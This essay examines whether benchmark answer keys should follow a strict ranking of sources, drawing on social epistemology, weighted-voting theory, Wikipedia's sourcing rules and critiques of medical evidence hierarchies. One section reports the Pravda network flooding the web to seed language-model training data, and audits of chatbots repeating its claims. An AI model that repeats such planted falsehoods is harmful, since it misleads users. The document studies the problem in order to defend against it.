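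Grundmann is among the firmest defenders of preemption and returned to it in the book *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026). But Grundmann's view allows for social evidence, and the strict priority rule leaves no room for it. The view therefore supports only a ban on graders replacing the experts' judgment with their own. Whether one expert body should prevail over all the others depends on how reliable the bodies are and whether they reached their views independently.

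Experts can also lie. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey argued that preemption leaves people defenceless against experts who abuse their standing, such as a gynaecologist who assaults a patient while assuring her that the procedure is routine. Hexsel answers that laypeople should defer to what an expert believes, and that the patient has ample reason to doubt that the doctor believes what he tells her. If Hexsel is right, a ranking of publishers needs an exception for statements that an institution has a motive to distort, such as a company's press release on the safety of its own product, which may differ from what its toxicologists believe.

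Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers, much as jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and then weigh the testimony. Jurors can spend days on a single verdict, but a benchmark may require thousands.

### Agreement between graders, audits and cost

Graders who weigh evidence often reach different conclusions, as the two reviews of Humanity's Last Exam did. Two graders who apply the same ranked list to the same question should reach the same verdict, unless they disagree about what a source means or whether it addresses the question. When graders agree, a difference between two models' scores reflects the models rather than who graded them, though the verdicts may still be wrong.

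A ranked list also lets outsiders check the graders' work. If the graders publish the list and record which page they used to settle each question, and on what date, anyone can retrace a verdict and find mistakes in applying the rule. An expert's overall judgment is much harder to retrace, because the expert may not be able to explain how much weight they gave each consideration.

Fixing the list before any model has answered limits how much graders' own opinions can influence the grading. A grader with strong views on gun control can't pick the friendliest study for each question if the list already determines which source counts. Lackey, though a critic of preemption, says that someone who knows they are bad at recognising sexism would do better to take a perceptive colleague's word than to weigh it against their own impressions, because the same bias would distort the weighing. Whoever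 draws up the list can still bias it, but critics can then examine one document instead of thousands of separate judgments.

Deferring to a fixed ranking can save a lot of time. On a test with 4,000 questions, three experts who each spend 20 minutes on every question would need 4,000 hours in total. One grader who spends five minutes per question looking up the highest-ranked source would need about 333. Evaluators could use some of the saved time to have experts check a random sample of the questions, which would also let them estimate the top source's error rate.

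### Resistance to floods of low-grade pages

A ranking also protects the answer key from people who publish the same falsehood many times. The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the Russian newspaper, consists of roughly 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read the sites, so researchers suspect that their operators are mainly trying to get the material into search results and the training data of language models.

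NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of responses, debunked them in 48% and gave no answer in the rest. NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, which was not limited to this network, found false claims in 35% of responses on news topics, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the chatbots stopped declining to answer.

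Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much smaller problem in a study for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, also from August 2025. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, and 8% cited a Pravda site. NewsGuard had deliberately included prompts that assumed the false claim was true or asked for help spreading it, which probably explains part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the network's pages surfaced mainly on topics that reputable outlets had hardly covered. All these chatbots date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models, but anyone can still publish pages in bulk, and AI has made writing them far cheaper.

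Goldman's analysis explains why bulk should not count as evidence. Suppose sources X and Y both state a claim H. Together, their statements multiply the odds that H is true by

[P(X states H | H) ÷ P(X states H | not H)] × [P(Y states H | X states H and H is true) ÷ P(Y states H | X states H and H is false)]

The first bracket measures how much more likely X is to state H if H is true than if H is false. If X states 80% of such claims when they are true and 20% when they are false, the first bracket is 4. If Y is equally reliable and worked independently, the second bracket is also 4, and the two statements together multiply the odds of H by 16. But if Y repeats X regardless of the truth, the second bracket is 1 and the product stays at 4, no matter how many more copies of X are added.

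Evaluators who simply count the pages supporting a claim treat every copy as independent evidence. Even if each page multiplied the odds that the claim is true by only 1.1, a hundred copies would multiply them by almost 14,000. Repetition can sway language models too, so having a model do the counting won't necessarily help. Copies are also difficult to detect when a network translates and rewords its articles.

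Under the strict priority rule, the number of pages at the bottom of the list makes no difference if a higher-ranked source covers the question. To change the answer key, a manipulator would have to get a false statement into the top source, which is usually harder than setting up websites. A false statement there would also be more damaging, because no other source could correct it.

The protection has a gap when higher-ranked sources haven't covered a claim, which is the situation in which Alyukov and colleagues found chatbots citing Pravda sites. If evaluators use the ranking only to break ties, and only the network has written about an invented incident, its pages all agree, so there is no conflict to resolve and the falsehood enters the answer key. Evaluators can close the gap by also barring sources below a certain rank from settling any question, even when no other source contradicts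 them. The test would then omit some true claims that only obscure sites have reported.

### How Wikipedia ranks its sources

Wikipedia has the best-known working source ranking. Under its general guideline on reliable sources, editors are expected to use publications with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy, and to treat scholarly work as usually the most reliable where it exists. Reliability also depends on the claim, so a newspaper may be a good source for an election result but a poor one for the cause of a disease.

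A stricter guideline for medicine favors textbooks, the guidelines of national or international expert bodies, and review articles, especially systematic reviews. It discourages editors from relying on single studies or on news reports about them. The guideline thus mixes a source hierarchy with an evidence hierarchy.

Editors also maintain a list of "perennial sources", the publications they have argued about most often. They rate each one as generally reliable, generally unreliable or somewhere in between, and some have different ratings for different subjects or periods. Editors can also "deprecate" a source, which generally prohibits its use, with a few exceptions such as citing it for its own statements.

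To move a source up or down, an editor opens a public discussion and presents evidence, such as fabricated stories or a failure to correct errors. In a formal discussion, an uninvolved editor usually judges the outcome by the strength of the arguments, not the number of votes. Editors deprecated the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, in this way in 2017. They later downgraded the technology site CNET, but only for articles published after November 2022, when it began running AI-written pieces that contained errors.

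Wikipedia's measured accuracy is good for an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, but it is weak evidence for the ranking. In 2005, experts who compared 42 pairs of science articles for the journal *Nature* found about four inaccuracies per Wikipedia article and three per *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article, though *Britannica* disputed the method. In 2014, Kräenbring and colleagues checked Wikipedia's information on 100 drugs against pharmacology textbooks and put its accuracy at 99.7%. Both studies predate Wikipedia's first deprecation of a source in 2017, and neither compared articles written under the sourcing rules with articles written without them. The drug study also judged Wikipedia against textbooks, which Wikipedia's medical guideline recommends as sources.

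Wikipedia's system is looser than the strict priority rule. Editors use the ranking to filter out unreliable sources. When the remaining sources disagree, the neutrality policy requires editors to describe the main views in proportion to their prominence in those sources, which is similar to weighting them. An answer key that allows only one verdict can't represent disagreement this way.

Evaluators can also revise the ranking, which partly answers the worry that a fixed list would make its errors permanent. The list has to stay fixed only during grading, so that every model is graded against the same answer key. Between editions, evaluators can demote a source that has done badly and rescore the old answers. But they will learn that it has done badly only if someone keeps comparing it with other sources, as Wikipedia's editors did with CNET, and graders who consult only the top-ranked source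 won't make that comparison.

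## When does a fixed ranking give the most accurate answers?

A strict ranking keeps large numbers of copied pages from distorting an answer key, but it discards evidence when the lower-ranked sources worked independently. How much accuracy this loses depends on how reliable each source is. On a yes-or-no question, the most accurate way to combine independent sources is a vote weighted by their reliability. Following the top source alone is as accurate only if that source is far more reliable than the others.

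### How much each vote should count

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out how much weight a group should give each member when some are right more often than others. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, reached the same result independently. Both pairs had committees and consultants in mind, but the same mathematics applies to agencies and journals.

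Let p be a source's reliability, meaning the share of questions of a given kind that it gets right. Its vote should then have the weight

w = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of 0, because its answer is no better than a coin toss. At 70% the weight is 0.85, at 90% it is 2.20, and at 99% it is 4.60. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence:

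1. Suppose yes and no are equally likely before the evaluator consults anyone. The odds of yes are then 1 to 1.
2. As in Goldman's formula, each independent report multiplies the odds. A source reports yes with probability p if yes is true and 1 − p if no is true, so its yes multiplies the odds of yes by p ÷ (1 − p), and its no divides them by the same number.
3. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the final odds is the total weight of the sources that report yes, minus the total weight of those that report no.
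4. The answer with the larger total is more likely to be true. An evaluator who always picks it will be right as often as the sources' reports allow.

In the pipe-coating example, suppose that the agency is right 90% of the time and each journal 70%. The agency's vote then carries as much weight as about 2.6 journals, so two journals that contradict it can't outvote it, but three can. If the agency alone answers yes, yes is nine times as likely as no. Three contrary journals lower the probability of yes to 41%. If all five journals contradict the agency, the probability is only 12%, yet the strict priority rule would still put yes in the answer key.

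Nitzan and Paroush (1984) show in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* that an evaluator can safely ignore every source but the best only when that source's weight is at least the sum of all the other weights. An agency that is right 85% of the time meets this condition against two journals that are each right 70% of the time. Against five such journals, it would have to be right 98.6% of the time.

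A small difference in reliability can change which rule is best. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three people are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the group does best by following the third person alone. If the weakest member improves from 55% to 65%, a simple majority vote becomes the best rule. In another example, two people are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Following one of the two best members gives 90.0% accuracy, and a simple majority gives 87.7%. A weighted vote gives 92.7%, because the three weaker members decide only when the two strong ones disagree.

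### What strict priority costs when sources are independent

With five independent journals, the weighted vote overrules the agency only if at least four of them contradict it. If they split three to two, the majority's margin is a single journal, which is too little. The weighted vote therefore gives the right answer in two situations:

- The agency is right and at least two journals agree with it. The chance that at least two of five journals are right is 1 − 0.3⁵ − 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ = 0.969, so this happens with probability 0.9 × 0.969 = 0.872.
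- The agency is wrong and at least four journals are right. The chance that at least four are right is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.528, so this happens with probability 0.1 × 0.528 = 0.053.

The two add up to an accuracy of 92.5% for the weighted vote, compared with 90% for strict priority. On a test of 1,000 such questions, the two rules would give different answers to about 81. The journals would be right on 53 of those and the agency on 28, so the weighted vote gains 25 correct answers.

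Evaluators could get the same 92.5% without calculating a logarithm by giving each of the six sources one vote and consulting the ranking only when the vote splits three to three. The agency then wins if at least two journals agree with it and loses if at least four contradict it, as in the weighted vote. Using the ranking to settle every conflict would lower accuracy by 2.5 points.

Deferring to the top-ranked source loses more accuracy as the number of independent sources the evaluator ignores grows. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of equally reliable, independent voters becomes more accurate as the group grows, provided each is right more than half the time. If fifteen independent journals were each right 70% of the time, their majority would be right 95% of the time, even without the agency.

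### When the journals copy one another

Now suppose all five journals reprint the same laboratory's report, which is right 70% of the time. The journals always agree, so their combined weight of 4.24 always exceeds the agency's 2.20. Evaluators who mistake them for independent sources will therefore follow them every time and be right on only 70% of questions, while evaluators who use strict priority will still be right on 90%.

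Evaluators who know about the copying can avoid the loss by counting the five journals as one source with a weight of 0.85. The agency then always outweighs them, so the weighted vote also gives 90%. Shapley and Grofman likewise recommend dividing any group with dependent members into blocs, estimating each bloc's reliability, and weighting each bloc as one voter.

If evaluators can't tell copies from independent work, the better rule depends on how often the journals copy. Suppose they copy one original on a share *c* of questions and work independently on the rest. The unadjusted weighted vote is then right on 92.5% − 22.5% × *c* of questions. This falls below 90% once *c* exceeds about 11%, which makes strict priority the better rule.

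Sources can make the same mistakes without copying. Five laboratories that use the same faulty corrosion test will tend to be wrong together. For experts who give numerical estimates, *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a formula for how much such overlap matters. If every pair of experts' errors has correlation ρ, then J experts are worth

J ÷ [1 + (J − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five experts are worth 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth slightly less than two. The formula doesn't carry over exactly to yes-or-no answers, but it shows why a long list of similar sources may add little.

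### When the agency gets worse

Suppose instead that the journals are independent but the agency loses its best chemists, and its reliability falls from 90% to 60%. If nobody notices, strict priority falls to 60% with it. Evaluators who keep using the old weights do much better:

0.6 × 0.969 + 0.4 × 0.528 = 0.793, or 79%

The old weights still overrate the agency, but four or more journals that agree can overrule it when it is wrong. If the evaluators notice the decline, they should cut the agency's weight from 2.20 to ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41, less than half the weight of one journal. The majority of the journals then decides every question, and the probability that at least three of the five are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 0.528 ≈ 84%.

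| Situation | Strict priority | Original weights | Corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency 90%, journals independent | 90% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Agency 90%, journals copy one original | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Agency 60%, journals independent | 60% | 79% | 84% |
| Agency 60%, journals copy one original | 60% | 70% | 70% |

Strict priority is exactly as accurate as the top source, regardless of the sources below it, so it is a good choice for evaluators who are confident in the top source but can't tell whether the others are independent. It works poorly if the top source might become less accurate without evaluators noticing, as a publication can when it changes how it produces articles.

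### Uneven odds, one-sided sources and open questions

These calculations assume that yes and no are equally likely before anyone consults a source, which is often false. Nitzan and Paroush handle this by adding ln(α ÷ (1 − α)) to the total for yes, where α is the prior probability of yes. They add a similar term when one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

The share of claims that are true to begin with can matter as much as the reliability of the source. In FactCheckQA, for example, fact-checkers had rated about seven claims false for every one they rated true. If an agency that is right 90% of the time endorses a claim from such a pool, the odds that the claim is true are only 9 to 7, or 56%. If a journal that is right 70% of the time disagrees, the probability falls to 36%. Under strict priority, the claim would still be marked true in the answer key.

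Nitzan and Paroush also assume that each source is equally reliable whichever answer is correct, but a cautious agency may not be. For example, an agency might call 99% of harmless products safe but issue a warning about only 60% of harmful ones. Its warning multiplies the odds of harm by 0.60 ÷ 0.01 = 60, enough to outweigh four opposing journals that are each 70% accurate. Its reassurance multiplies the odds of safety by only 0.99 ÷ 0.40, about 2.5, so two such journals can outweigh it. A list that gives the agency a single rank treats its warnings and reassurances as equally trustworthy.

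Agreement between lower-ranked sources is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers. Suppose a question has ten plausible years as answers, and a source that errs is equally likely to pick any of the nine wrong ones. Two independent journals that are each right 70% of the time will rarely make the same mistake. If both give one year and the agency gives another, the journals' year is more than five times as likely to be right. On a yes-or-no question, the agency's answer would be more likely to be right. The journals' advantage shrinks if one wrong year is especially popular, because both may then choose it.

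### Take-the-best

There is also a practical case for strict rankings. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed a rule called take-the-best as a model of how people guess. Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities is larger. If they have heard of only one, they pick that one. Otherwise they consider clues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and stop at the first that favours one city. If no clue does, they pick at random. One clue is whether a city has a team in the top soccer league. When only one of the two cities has a team, that city is the larger one 87% of the time.

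Take-the-best is the strict priority rule applied to clues instead of sources. Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested it on every pair of Germany's 83 largest cities, using nine clues to judge which city was larger and simulating people who knew different amounts. It did surprisingly well, choosing the larger city 65.8% of the time on average. A weighted count of the clues also scored 65.8%, and multiple regression, a statistical method that fits a weight to each clue, scored 65.7%.

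The order of the clues contributed little to that success. A version of the rule that used them in random order scored 64.7%, about one point less.

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) gives a theorem by Martignon and Hoffrage on when a strict ranking of clues produces the same answers as a weighted sum. This happens if each clue's weight is larger than all the lower weights put together, as with ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The lower-ranked clues then cannot change the answer, even if they all point the other way. The researchers examined 20 real data sets, on subjects such as house prices and homelessness, and the weights met this condition in four of them.

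The condition quickly becomes harder to meet as the list of sources grows. If the lowest of six independent sources is right 60% of the time, the five above it, from lowest to highest, must be right at least 60%, 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8% of the time. Few evaluators could show that their sources differ this much in accuracy.

A strict ranking of clues often gives the same answer as a weighted sum, even when the condition fails. Şimşek compared the two methods on 51 data sets in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*. When each clue was reduced to a yes or no, only 17% of the fitted models, on average, had weights that met the condition. Yet in the typical data set the two methods agreed on 96% of comparisons, or 85% when the clues kept their full numerical values. Lower-ranked clues, even combined, seldom outweigh the first clue that separates the options.

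The pipe-coating example is similar, since strict priority and the weighted vote agree on 92% of questions. But most of the journals contradict the agency on the other 8%, and a test of disputed claims would contain many more such questions.

### When nobody knows how reliable the sources are

Strict orders can even predict better than weighted sums when the weights are estimated from too little data. A method that fits many weights may fit accidents of a small sample and then predict new cases poorly, which statisticians call overfitting. Parpart, Jones and Love show this with house prices in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. Take-the-best predicted new comparisons better than regression after 20 training cases but worse after 100.

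The same problem affects attempts to find the perfect ranking. Gigerenzer and colleagues report a test in which researchers used half of the German cities to rank the clues, then predicted the sizes of the other half. The order based on each clue's individual accuracy predicted those sizes better than the order that best fit the first half.

However, even a simple ranking takes some data to get right. Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples*, compared several methods on 63 data sets. When they trained each method on half of the objects, the average accuracy on the other half was

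- 74.7% for logistic regression, which fits a weight to each clue,
- 74.3% for take-the-best,
- 73.4% for the single best clue, and
- 72.5% for equal votes.

With very few training cases, equal votes generally did best. An evaluator who knows almost nothing about the sources' reliability therefore has more reason to count them equally than to rank them strictly, as long as they are independent. If some sources may be copies of others, equal votes are riskier than a strict ranking.

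Parpart and colleagues dispute that ignoring information is ever the best policy. They prove that take-the-best is equivalent to Bayesian inference with an infinitely strong prior, a starting assumption that no amount of data can change. Methods with a weaker prior, which data can change, did better in all their simulations. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) similarly uses take-the-best as a starting point that guides predictions when data are scarce and is overridden when they are plentiful. An answer key built this way would start with a ranking and adjust how much each source counts based on checked cases.

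These studies support source hierarchies only indirectly. They tested clues about cities and houses rather than sources, and take-the-best ranked those clues by measured accuracy. Evaluators who put official bodies first because of their standing haven't yet measured how accurate those bodies are.

### What an evaluator would have to measure

To choose between a strict ranking and a weighted vote, evaluators need to know how often each source is right on the kind of question in the test. They have to establish the correct answers without relying on the source they are checking. For example, they could send the coating to a laboratory for testing, or look up old disputes that later evidence settled. Both methods are imperfect because questions that have been settled may be easier than the rest.

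A small number of checks can be enough to find out which of two sources is more accurate. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, Şimşek and Buckmann's formula gives a 60% chance of ranking them correctly after one checked question, 87% after ten and 98% after 30. If they are right 90% and 85% of the time, reaching a 95% chance takes about 235 questions, but ranking them wrongly matters less because following the worse source lowers accuracy by only five percentage points.

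Setting weights takes more data. If the agency gets 90 of 100 checked questions right, its true reliability could plausibly be from 84% to 96%. At 84%, its vote should count about as much as two journals' votes, and at 96% nearly as much as four.

Evaluators also need to know whether the sources are independent. Shared mistakes are the best sign that they aren't, since two good sources will often agree by both being right. If two independent journals are each right 70% of the time, both should be wrong on about 18 of 200 yes-or-no questions, or 9%. If one copies the other, both will be wrong on about 60. Evaluators should compare the journals with the agency in the same way, because journals that just repeat the agency add no evidence when they agree with it.

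Evaluators also need to recheck reliability regularly. If they check 30 answers a year, they should expect about three errors from an agency that is 90% accurate and twelve from one that is 60% accurate, so they would probably notice a drop that large. A drop from 90% to 85% would add only one or two errors, which could easily happen by chance.

When nobody knows the correct answers, an easier way to estimate a source's reliability is to measure how often it agrees with the majority. Shapley and Grofman note that, under reasonable assumptions, this rate is a good guide to how much weight a voter should get, and some algorithms for learning source reliability use a similar idea. But the method can fail when sources copy each other. If all five journals repeat one original, they always form the majority, so they would appear to be right 100% of the time. The agency, which is right on 90% of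 questions, would agree with them on only 66% and appear to be the least reliable of the six sources.

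## What do philosophers of science object to in evidence hierarchies?

Medicine has used ranked lists of evidence since 1979, when the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination published the first one. Many bodies have since adopted one, including the World Health Organization and NICE, which assesses treatments for Britain's health service (Blunt, 2015, *Hierarchies of Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine*). Philosophers of science have argued about these lists for more than two decades. The lists rank study methods rather than publishers, but much of the argument also bears on whether a ranking of publishers can be used to settle what is true.

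### The Oxford levels

One of the best-known lists comes from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine. Stegenga (2013), in *Down with the Hierarchies*, uses the version that was online early that year as a typical example:

| Level | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| 1a | Systematic review of randomised trials with consistent results |
| 1b | Single randomised trial with a precise result |
| 1c | "All or none" |
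| 2a | Systematic review of cohort studies with consistent results |
| 2b | Single cohort study, or a low-quality randomised trial |
| 2c | "Outcomes" research |
| 3a | Systematic review of case–control studies with consistent results |
| 3b | Single case–control study |
| 4 | Case series, and poor cohort or case–control studies |
| 5 | Expert opinion without explicit critical appraisal, or based on physiology, laboratory research or first principles |

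In a cohort study, researchers follow people who did and didn't get a treatment and compare what happens to them. In a case–control study, they start with people who have a disease and compare their past with that of similar people who don't have it. Both are observational, because the researchers don't decide who gets the treatment. "All or none" covers dramatic changes, as when every patient used to die and some now survive.

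Expert opinion is at the bottom of the Oxford table unless the experts have explicitly appraised the evidence. A source hierarchy that puts official bodies first can reverse this order, because an official statement may contain only a committee's opinion.

The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine explains that a shorter version of the hierarchy, from 2011, was meant to help doctors decide which evidence to look at first when they have a few minutes, or at most a few hours, to choose a treatment. It covers five types of evidence: systematic reviews, randomised trials, cohort studies, case series and reasoning about mechanisms. For example, a search for articles on the drug warfarin and atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, found 2,175, and a filter for random allocation reduced these to seven.

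The centre also warns that the levels are not a definitive judgment of quality. An observational study that found a dramatic effect can be stronger evidence than a systematic review of a few inconclusive trials. Stegenga quotes blunter advice to doctors from a 2005 textbook: "if a study wasn't randomised, we suggest that you stop reading it".

### What it means to rank higher

People who defend or attack these lists often leave unclear what the order means. Jerkert (2021), in *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies*, distinguishes four meanings. For randomised trials ranked above observational studies, they are:

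- **Non-overlapping:** every randomised trial gives stronger evidence than every observational study. In an even stricter version, one trial outweighs any number of observational studies combined.
- **Other things equal:** a trial gives stronger evidence than an observational study that is like it in every other respect.
- **Typically stronger:** the median trial, for instance, gives stronger evidence than the median observational study.
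- **Ideally stronger:** the best trial that researchers could carry out in practice gives stronger evidence than the best observational study.

The strict priority rule matches the stricter version of the non-overlapping reading. Jerkert rejects that reading for anyone with time to assess the evidence, because trials and observational studies both vary in quality. It may be adequate for a doctor who has only minutes. The "other things equal" reading is hard to apply because trials and observational studies usually differ in many ways besides randomisation, such as which patients they admit.

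The two remaining readings are "typically stronger" and "ideally stronger", and neither is enough to decide between two actual studies that conflict. Suppose researchers pair randomised trials with observational studies at random, and the trial is the stronger evidence in 70% of the pairs. Trials are then typically stronger, but a reader who always follows the trial will rely on the weaker evidence in the other 30%.

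Blunt likewise finds that hierarchies differ so much that most philosophical criticism applies only to some of them. That criticism does not apply to hierarchies whose users make only modest claims for them, those with conditions for moving evidence up or down, or those meant as shortcuts. Blunt has other objections to each kind, for example that modest claims are too weak to guide a doctor and that nobody has shown that the shortcuts improve patients' care.

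### Ideal trials and real ones

Stegenga's first argument is that a justification for ranking ideal types of study doesn't extend to the actual studies people have to use. An ideal trial does deserve a special place. If two groups of patients are alike in every cause of recovery except the treatment, and more of the treated patients recover, the treatment must have caused some of the recoveries. *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (Cartwright 2011) calls a method with this property a "clincher", because its result logically implies the conclusion if its assumptions hold. Other methods "vouch" for a conclusion by making it more credible.

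In a real trial, those assumptions may fail, or researchers may measure the wrong thing. Stegenga's example is RECORD, a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. Smaller trials had suggested that the drug caused heart disease and deaths, and its manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, started RECORD to show that it was safe. The main outcome combined all hospital stays and deaths from any cardiovascular cause, and many of these very likely had nothing to do with the drug.

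A broad outcome like this can hide a harm. Suppose 20 in 1,000 patients have a heart attack on the comparison treatment and 30 in 1,000 on the drug, an increase of 50%. If the researchers also count 80 unrelated hospital stays per 1,000 patients in each group, the totals become 100 and 110, and the increase shrinks to 10%. RECORD's patients were also 99% white and unusually healthy, with heart attacks at about 40% of the rate among comparable people outside the trial.

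RECORD was not a rare exception. Stegenga cites two reviews of trial quality:

- One covered 107 trials of a single treatment. In 85% of them, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the people who enrolled patients had been kept from knowing which treatment came next. They judged most of the trials to be at high risk of bias.
- The other covered 127 trials from eleven meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies. Only 15% of the trials reported how the researchers had randomised patients.

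Both reviews partly measured how well researchers reported their trials, and some researchers may have randomised properly without describing it. Even so, a reader who can't tell whether a trial was sound has little reason to let it outweigh all other evidence.

Stegenga concedes that poor trials alone don't refute the ranking, since every observational study might be even worse. But that is very unlikely. Large observational studies provided the first evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and they were surely more convincing than a sloppy trial.

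### What randomisation guarantees

Worrall (2002), in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?*, disputes a common defence of randomised trials, that random allocation controls for every other cause of the outcome, including unknown ones. He objects that a single random split can leave the groups unbalanced by chance. With indefinitely many possible causes, the groups may even be likely to differ in at least one. If there were 100 independent causes, each with a 5% chance of being badly unbalanced, the chance that at least one was badly unbalanced would be 99.4%.

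Worrall does accept one argument for randomising. Doctors who choose which patients get a new treatment may, without meaning to, give it to those most likely to do well. Random allocation prevents this selection bias, but Worrall thinks researchers could also prevent it in other ways.

The best reply is that a trial doesn't need to balance every cause. Maziarz argues in *Randomized experiments and causal inference*, as the statistician Stephen Senn and others had, that only the combined influence of all the causes matters. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients would recover without treatment, for whatever mixture of reasons. If researchers split the 1,000 at random into two equal groups, the shares who would have recovered anyway will differ by less than about six percentage points 95% of the time. With 10,000 patients, the figure is about two points. The number of hidden causes doesn't affect this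 calculation, because their joint effect is already reflected in which patients would recover without treatment.

Worrall is right that randomisation doesn't guarantee balanced groups in any single trial. But he is wrong to treat it as just one way of avoiding selection bias, because it also lets researchers calculate how large a chance imbalance is likely to be. Observational researchers can adjust for the causes they know about, but they have no comparable way to work out how large the imbalance in unknown causes is likely to be.

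The philosopher Jeremy Howick, who led the team that revised the Oxford levels, defends the ranking in his 2011 book, *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine*. According to Maziarz, Howick grants that trials of limited size may leave the groups unbalanced, but holds that they still do better than other designs and so deserve priority. This argument supports calling trials "typically stronger" evidence, but it doesn't show that a trial should prevail whenever it conflicts with other evidence.

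Worrall's account of a treatment for newborns shows what can go wrong when people insist on randomised evidence. More than 80% of babies with persistent pulmonary hypertension, a failure of blood flow through the lungs, had died under conventional care. In the late 1970s, doctors introduced ECMO, which adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Over several years, Bartlett's team in Michigan saw death rates below 20% with ECMO. They were confident that it worked, but felt compelled to run a randomised trial because they expected colleagues to give little weight to comparisons with past patients.

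To limit the harm, they used a design that shifts the odds of assignment towards whichever treatment is doing better. The first baby received ECMO and lived, and the second received conventional care and died. The next eight all received ECMO and lived, as did two more whom the doctors treated after the trial formally ended. Critics replied that the results were unconvincing because only one baby had received conventional care, and they called for further trials.

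If ECMO had been no better than conventional care, each baby would have had about a 20% chance of surviving, and the chance of all eleven surviving would have been 0.2¹¹, or about one in 49 million. This assumes that the babies were as ill as earlier patients and that other care hadn't improved. Critics could reasonably question these assumptions, but neither milder illness nor better care could plausibly explain the whole difference. Anyone who set the earlier death rate aside because those patients hadn't been randomised was discarding the most informative evidence available.

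### Different questions need different rankings

Second, Stegenga argues that a ranking that is good for one kind of question may be bad for another. Randomised trials are best suited to testing whether a treatment has its intended benefit. Researchers often choose patients, outcomes and statistical methods that make benefits easier to detect and harms harder. According to Stegenga, most serious harms are discovered only after a drug is approved, through observational studies and doctors' reports of individual cases.

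Part of the problem is that trials can be too small to detect rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including even one case. A doctor who sees three cases in a month may be the first to notice the harm, though the Oxford levels rank that evidence below the trial's.

Jerkert thinks the important distinction is between outcomes researchers specified in advance and those they didn't, rather than between benefits and harms. In a trial for a deadly disease, survival is a benefit and death is a harm, but the trial measures both equally well because one is the absence of the other. Trials are weak at finding harms nobody thought to look for. Since many side effects are unexpected, this narrows Stegenga's objection without removing it.

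Cartwright also sees a problem with evidence about benefits. A sound trial supports the claim that a treatment works for the people in the trial, but a doctor or a government needs to know that "it will work for us". Researchers usually advise looking for trials of similar people. But it is hard to judge who is similar enough without knowing all the factors that matter, and researchers run trials because they don't know them all.

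In Cartwright's view, linking the two claims requires understanding why the treatment works and what else it needs in order to work. A magnet attracts metal, but it won't lift wood or a piece of iron that is too heavy. A handful of trials can't supply this knowledge, and many guidelines don't require it. Someone writing a truthfulness test faces this problem as soon as they word a question. The answer to "Does this drug prevent strokes?" may be different for the trial's patients, who were 60 on average, than for frail people of 85.

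### Combining evidence

People who use an evidence hierarchy usually ignore the lower-ranked kinds of evidence when they have several kinds. Stegenga objects that the ranking gives them no way to do better. If one trial shows a small benefit, four cohort studies show none and laboratory work suggests that the drug never reaches the right tissue, they can't work out from a list of levels how much each finding should change their confidence that the drug works. Jerkert, who is more sympathetic to hierarchies, largely agrees on this point.

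Cartwright observes that physicists mostly rely on large collections of varied results, each of which supports a claim without proving it. Nobody has a checklist for handling such evidence, which may explain why medical guidelines favor methods that can prove a claim.

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argue that a causal claim needs both statistical evidence that the cause makes a difference to the outcome and evidence of a mechanism that explains how. Statistics alone may reflect a hidden third factor, and a mechanism that works in a dish may do nothing in a patient because other processes cancel it out. Most hierarchies put evidence of mechanisms at or near the bottom, so their users would rarely consult it once they had a trial.

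The Russo–Williamson thesis goes too far as a strict requirement, and Howick has criticized this line of argument. Doctors had good reason to believe that aspirin relieves pain decades before anyone discovered how. The thesis is still sensible as advice to look at mechanisms when the statistics leave room for doubt, but a strict ranking rules out following that advice.

A ranking also discards information that a score keeps. If three studies score 90, 88 and 40 out of 100 for quality, a ranking records only that they came first, second and third. Someone who wants to combine their results needs to know that the first two are nearly equal in quality and the last is far behind.

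### GRADE and the case for scores

Hierarchies have become more flexible since Worrall wrote. One example is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating medical evidence that more than 100 organisations had said they used by 2021. Evidence from randomised trials starts as "high" quality and evidence from observational studies as "low". Assessors then move it up or down a four-level scale of high, moderate, low and very low.

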